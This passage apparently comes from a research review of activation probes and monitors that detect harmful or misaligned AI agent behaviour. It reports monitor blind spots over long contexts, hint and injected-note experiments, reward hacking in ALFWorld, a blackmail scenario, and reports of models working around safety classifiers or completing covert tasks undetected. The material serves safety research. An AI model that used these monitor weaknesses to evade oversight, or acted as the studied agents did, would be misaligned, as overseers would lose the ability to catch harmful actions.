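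Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had studied cascades earlier, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, required almost no extra computation, and worked well as the first stage of a cascade. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for agents that the company uses internally. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

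### Probes that follow an agent as it works

A monitor for an agent should raise the alarm before the agent completes a harmful action, so it needs an up-to-date score after every token. This doesn't require rereading the transcript. Kramár and colleagues show that each head of an attention probe only has to store its current average $A$ and the total weight $Z$ so far. When a new token arrives with weight $e^{s}$ and value $v$, the update is

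$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z + e^{s}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A + \frac{e^{s}}{Z_{\text{new}}}\,(v - A).$$

A drawback of this average is that each new token moves it less and less, because $Z$ never shrinks. After 126,000 tokens of equal weight, one more token moves it by less than a hundred-thousandth of the gap between $v$ and $A$.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that can forget. They work at Reflection AI, and the probe monitors the company's model Beam for cyber misuse. At each token it reduces an activation of 5,120 numbers to 64 features, then uses them to update a memory $m$ of 128 numbers. The update has the form

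$$m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t\odot c_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. The probe computes both the new content $c_t$ and the gate $g_t$ from the current features. Where the gate is close to 0, the old number stays, and where it is close to 1, the new one replaces it.

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations of up to 221,000 tokens, mostly between users and agents. A language model had divided the conversations into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled about a million chunks as harmful or harmless. The table compares this recurrent probe with two others on held-out conversations, with each threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The last two columns are AUROCs that count only thresholds with false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

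| Probe | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged | Finding harmful chunks | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| No memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention over everything so far | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 0.930 |

The three probes were almost equally good at identifying conversations that contained something harmful. They differed more in locating the harmful part, where the attention probe did worse than the probe without memory, perhaps because the slow-moving average can stay high after a harmful request even if the agent refuses. The probe without memory does well because the model's own attention has already put much of the relevant context into each activation.

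Training labels also affect how well a probe can locate harm. Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent design with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk. Its score for finding harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score for finding harmful conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. A developer who tested only on whole conversations would miss the drop in the request score.

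An alarm can still come too late. The recurrent probe first raised an alarm in the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful conversations, earlier in 10%, and later in 28%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%.

Other recent monitors score unfinished transcripts in simpler ways. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) follows a probe through a model's written reasoning and keeps the highest score so far, so the score can't fall when the reasoning turns harmless. *AgentDecept* (2026) detects deception in long tasks with tools, also using the highest token score. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) takes a classifier for complete agent runs and applies it to incomplete ones without further training. The classifier flagged more harmful outputs at every stage of generation than a monitor built for streaming text.

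### What happens after 100,000 tokens of agent work

Alfano and colleagues found that detection got worse as the number of tokens before a chunk increased, both for probes and for language models that read the text. The recurrent probe performed best however many tokens came before the chunk. But only 29 of the conversations in this comparison had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, and long conversations differed in content from short ones, so the decline may not be due to length.

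Harm also tended to start early. Only 91 of the synthetic and purchased test conversations had their first harmful chunk after the first 8,000 tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well probes would work on an agent that behaves well for 100,000 tokens and then does something harmful.

The evidence on false alarms is better. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens, the recurrent probe flagged 0.56% and the attention probe flagged 1.62%. The recurrent probe also flagged fewer of the sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, although the uncertainty in that comparison is large.

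A memory like this could in principle connect a login at step 900 with a file at step 12. At 16 bits per number, 128 numbers can hold 2,048 bits, enough for 20 passwords of six arbitrary tokens. But the password would first have to pass through 64 features that the probe learned for recognising harmful chunks, and training does little to make the probe store a harmless-looking password or keep it that long. Alfano and colleagues gave their labelling model the earlier conversation when it judged each chunk, so some chunks may have been labelled harmful because of distant events, but they don't report results for such cases separately.

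## Do a model's activations reveal more about an agent's behaviour than its transcript?

A bottleneck in the activations could greatly weaken oversight if activations reveal things that a reader of the transcript would miss. If a second language model could learn everything it needed from the transcript, the bottleneck would matter little, because developers could monitor the text instead.

In one sense, activations can't contain anything extra, because the full text and the model's weights determine them, apart from rounding. Oldfield and colleagues relied on this when they trained their cache-reading monitors. They rebuilt the cache by replaying each conversation's exact tokens through the model instead of saving it, and monitors trained on the rebuilt cache did almost exactly as well as those trained on the original cache.

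Activations are useful in practice if they make something easy to detect that is hard to infer from the text. In the earlier example, a reader of the transcript can see the agent learn that nobody reviews a server's logs and later choose that server, but can only guess whether one caused the other. The activations come from the computation that produced the choice, so they may contain evidence of the connection.

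### Would the answer have changed without the hint?

Oldfield and colleagues tested monitors on causal questions of this kind. Their first task used anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. With its written reasoning switched off, the model answered A for yes or B for no, both with and without a hint about what the user thought. The researchers kept only the cases where the model's answer with the hint matched the hint. The monitor then had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without it.

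In the second task, an agent used a tool to fetch a proposed code change (a pull request) and then accepted or rejected it. The researchers added a note to the tool's result saying a human had already approved the code and the agent should accept it. The monitor had to decide whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. Every case in both tasks contained the hint or the note, so detecting it alone did not help a monitor.

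Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on altered versions of each conversation to measure how much the original computations contributed. These monitors still had to predict what had happened in the original conversation. In the paraphrased version, another language model reworded the user's message. The serialised version kept the wording but put the whole conversation inside a single user message. The system-prompted version kept the wording and the turns, and added an opening instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay.

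Two baselines needed no training. One asked the model the monitor's question directly. The other used the answer margin, which is how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative in the original run. A narrow margin suggests that the hint may have changed the answer. The table gives AUROCs for both tasks.

| Monitor | Hints, Qwen3-14B | Hints, Qwen3-32B | Hints, Gemma-4-12B | Hints, Gemma-4-31B | Pull requests, Qwen3-14B | Pull requests, Gemma-4-12B |
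|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The best trained monitor in every column used the original computations, but its AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.014 higher than that of the best altered version. The smallest gain, for Gemma-4-12B on hints, could be due to chance. The largest, for Qwen3-32B, is more useful than it looks because it removed about a third of the ranking errors that remained at an AUROC of 0.96.

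The altered versions are a demanding comparison, because the same model rereads the conversation and the monitor reads the resulting activations. The results show that rereading can recover most of the useful information, but not that a smaller or different model could do the same from the text. However, Oldfield and colleagues cite recent experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which access to activations did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour.

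### Cases where the wording changes the behaviour

Rewording the post changed the correct label for 13 to 17% of the forum test cases. The model followed the hint in both wordings, so the label changed because the model's answer without the hint did. Every monitor did worse on these cases. The monitor with the original computations did best for all four models, often by more than on the other cases. The answer margin was much less reliable, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases.

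Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the original activations help. The model may have been nearly undecided in these cases, so that small differences in the computation affected its answer, and a replay in a slightly different context didn't reproduce those differences. If so, the original activations would help most with close decisions, which are also the ones a single earlier remark is most likely to change.

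All of this evidence comes from short interactions. Oldfield and colleagues capped sequences at 4,096 tokens for the forum task and 6,144 for pull requests, and each answer was a single token. The transcript before step 900 is at least 20 times longer. At that length, either the activations or the transcript could reveal more. A model that rereads the transcript has the same narrow heads and attention dilution as the original, but it can be given the monitoring question at the start and so carry relevant facts forward as it reads.

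### The situation or the coming action

A monitor has to predict a harmful action to stop it. A probe can seem to predict such actions when it only recognises situations where they are common. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) describes three readouts that looked convincing but failed as warnings.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction in the activations perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original. Yet it never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer that the researchers had started for it.

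In Llama-3.1-8B, activations at the end of such unsafe openings identified the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's next behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one subject and tested it on another, it brought no improvement in five of six combinations.

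The third case used emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B's activations, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The emotion readings made sense. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, their activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged, so no reading taken before that point can predict an action that depends on the difference. Adding emotion directions to the activations affected behaviour, but comparisons with unrelated directions, such as cats and weather, weakened the case that the emotions were responsible.

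### Reward-hacking scores in agents that act

The reward-hacking experiments in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* had a similar result for one kind of action but not another. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where the researchers had added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned five versions of a Qwen model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. A classifier then scored the activations during each step's reasoning for signs of reward hacking.

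| Training data | Mean reward-hacking score | Share of actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest score but rarely cheated, while the Mix50 model scored slightly lower but cheated in almost half its actions. The score therefore partly reflects how the model was trained rather than what it is about to do.

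The researchers also tried to predict the next action. For bad actions in general, including invalid moves and steps backwards, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.565. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 20% of the bad actions, the same as flagging steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and whether a way to cheat was available, raised the AUROC to 0.667. Most of those facts are also visible in the transcript.

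For explicit exploits, the activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.769, and flagging 20% of steps caught 68% of the exploits. Adding context didn't help. But this test combined steps from all five models, and judging by the rates in the table, Mix50 produced about three quarters of the exploits, so the score's performance may partly reflect differences between models. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the score also reached 0.834 within Mix50 in one setting, though on only 39 exploits.

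The same study included agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but tested only one predictor there. That predictor combined the activation score with uncertainty, so we can't tell what context would have added. Its AUROC for predicting a bad purchase by the Qwen agent was 0.596, based on 30 such purchases.

### Does the agent need a tool?

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used probes to predict whether each step of an agent's multi-step task required a tool. The probes took the average of the activations over the last 32 tokens before each action. Linear probes on the raw activations were right 82% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse, at 75% and 71%, but Tatsat and Shater prefer them because a person can inspect which features led to a prediction.

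A second probe classified the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high. It was 94% accurate on raw activations from GPT-OSS, though always answering "low" would have been right 86% of the time. It correctly identified 64 of 83 high-risk calls.

When GPT-OSS ran the tasks itself, it failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one. The probe on autoencoder features flagged about 75% of these omissions, which would be useful in practice. It also flagged a similar share, 74%, of all the steps that required a tool in the ordinary test set, so its output seems to have depended little on whether the model went on to make the call. We would expect this, because the probe was trained on labels that recorded the correct action, not the model's own. The probe detects what the situation requires. A language model reading the transcript might do that equally well, but Tatsat and Shater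 didn't test one.

### Predicting an answer from the reasoning before it

Better evidence that activations reveal more than the transcript comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, probes used activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Across seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, probes with max pooling had an average AUROC of 0.96. Three language models made the same prediction from the written reasoning, and the best of the three for each monitored model averaged 0.83.

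Some of that gap may come from how the probes were trained. They learned from the monitored models' own answers, which an automatic classifier had labelled, so they could have picked up the classifier's labelling patterns. But probes trained on existing collections of harmful and harmless text, without any of the models' answers, still averaged 0.92.

In 3 to 12% of cases, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, or the reverse. These cases matter most because the text is misleading. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probes detected only about 40% of harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning. The probes' performance also depended heavily on pooling. Averaged over all models and kinds of training data, probes that read only the last token had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for max pooling.

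Other comparisons are mixed. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports that a linear probe on the reasoning significantly outperformed people, capable language models and text classifiers at predicting whether an answer would be safe. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, trained probes for 18 signs of misalignment, covering behaviours such as strategic deception and self-preservation. On conversations unlike the training data, their probes had an AUROC of 0.935, which only matched a strong language model reading the text.

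### What developers have found in their own models

Developers have used activation monitoring on their own models but have published less detailed results. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, an automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile, and these included episodes of strategic manipulation and of the model bypassing security. In one transcript, a feature associated with guilt was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. That proposal was in the text, so the activations helped Anthropic find the episode but weren't the only evidence of it. The notes don't include transcript lengths, so they are not evidence about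 long runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. The card's summary doesn't specify whether these findings came from text or activations. One reason not to rely on text alone is that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

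OpenAI has used both transcripts and activations for monitoring. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session ends. In the OpenAI cascade described earlier, activation probes run first. Cost alone could justify that order, even if the probes detect nothing that the text wouldn't show. But because the probes run first, a bottleneck in the activations would limit the whole cascade.

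### How to measure a long-context blind spot

None of these experiments varies how far back an action's cause lies while also checking that the model still uses that cause. A direct test could extend Oldfield and colleagues' paired conversations.

Take the choice of server. Two transcripts would be identical except for one early line. In one, the agent reads that nobody reviews server B's logs, and in the other, the line is about something irrelevant. Everything between that line and the choice would be a fixed recording of ordinary work, so the agent couldn't pass the information on in writing. The effect of the line is

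$$\Delta = P(\text{B} \mid \text{line about the logs}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{neutral line}).$$

The total length should stay fixed, for example at 126,000 tokens, while the line moves from 1,000 to 124,000 tokens before the choice. Otherwise the effects of distance and length would be mixed up.

A large $\Delta$ confirms that the model uses the line. Researchers could then edit the cache to find out how the information reaches the choice. If the final step reads the line directly, replacing the keys and values of the line's tokens with those from the neutral transcript should remove the effect. If later tokens have already copied the information, the effect should remain until the researchers replace the later tokens' keys and values too.

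The monitors would receive only transcripts that contain the line about the logs. They would have to distinguish cases where the line changed the choice from cases where the agent would have chosen server B anyway, perhaps because that server was faster. A monitor that only recognises the line would score no better than chance. Training another monitor on the neutral transcripts would show how much a monitor can predict from the task alone.

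The comparison should include a linear probe at the last position, a pooled probe over the final step, an adapter that reads the cache and a language model that reads the whole transcript. Researchers should train each twice, once on short distances only and once on the distance being tested. If a probe fails only after short-distance training, training it on the tested distance can fix the problem. If it fails both times while the cache-reading adapter succeeds, the information is in the cache but the probe can't recover it from the activations it reads.

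A monitor's blind spot begins at the distance where its AUROC falls while $\Delta$ remains large. If $\Delta$ also falls, the model is losing the event too. The researchers should select cases with similar values of $\Delta$ at every distance so that the cases are comparable.

With 200 positive and 200 negative cases per distance, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.016. That is just small enough to detect a fall of 0.05 between two distances, but not a difference of 0.014. Processing both versions of 400 transcripts takes about 100 million tokens per distance, a modest amount for an open model.
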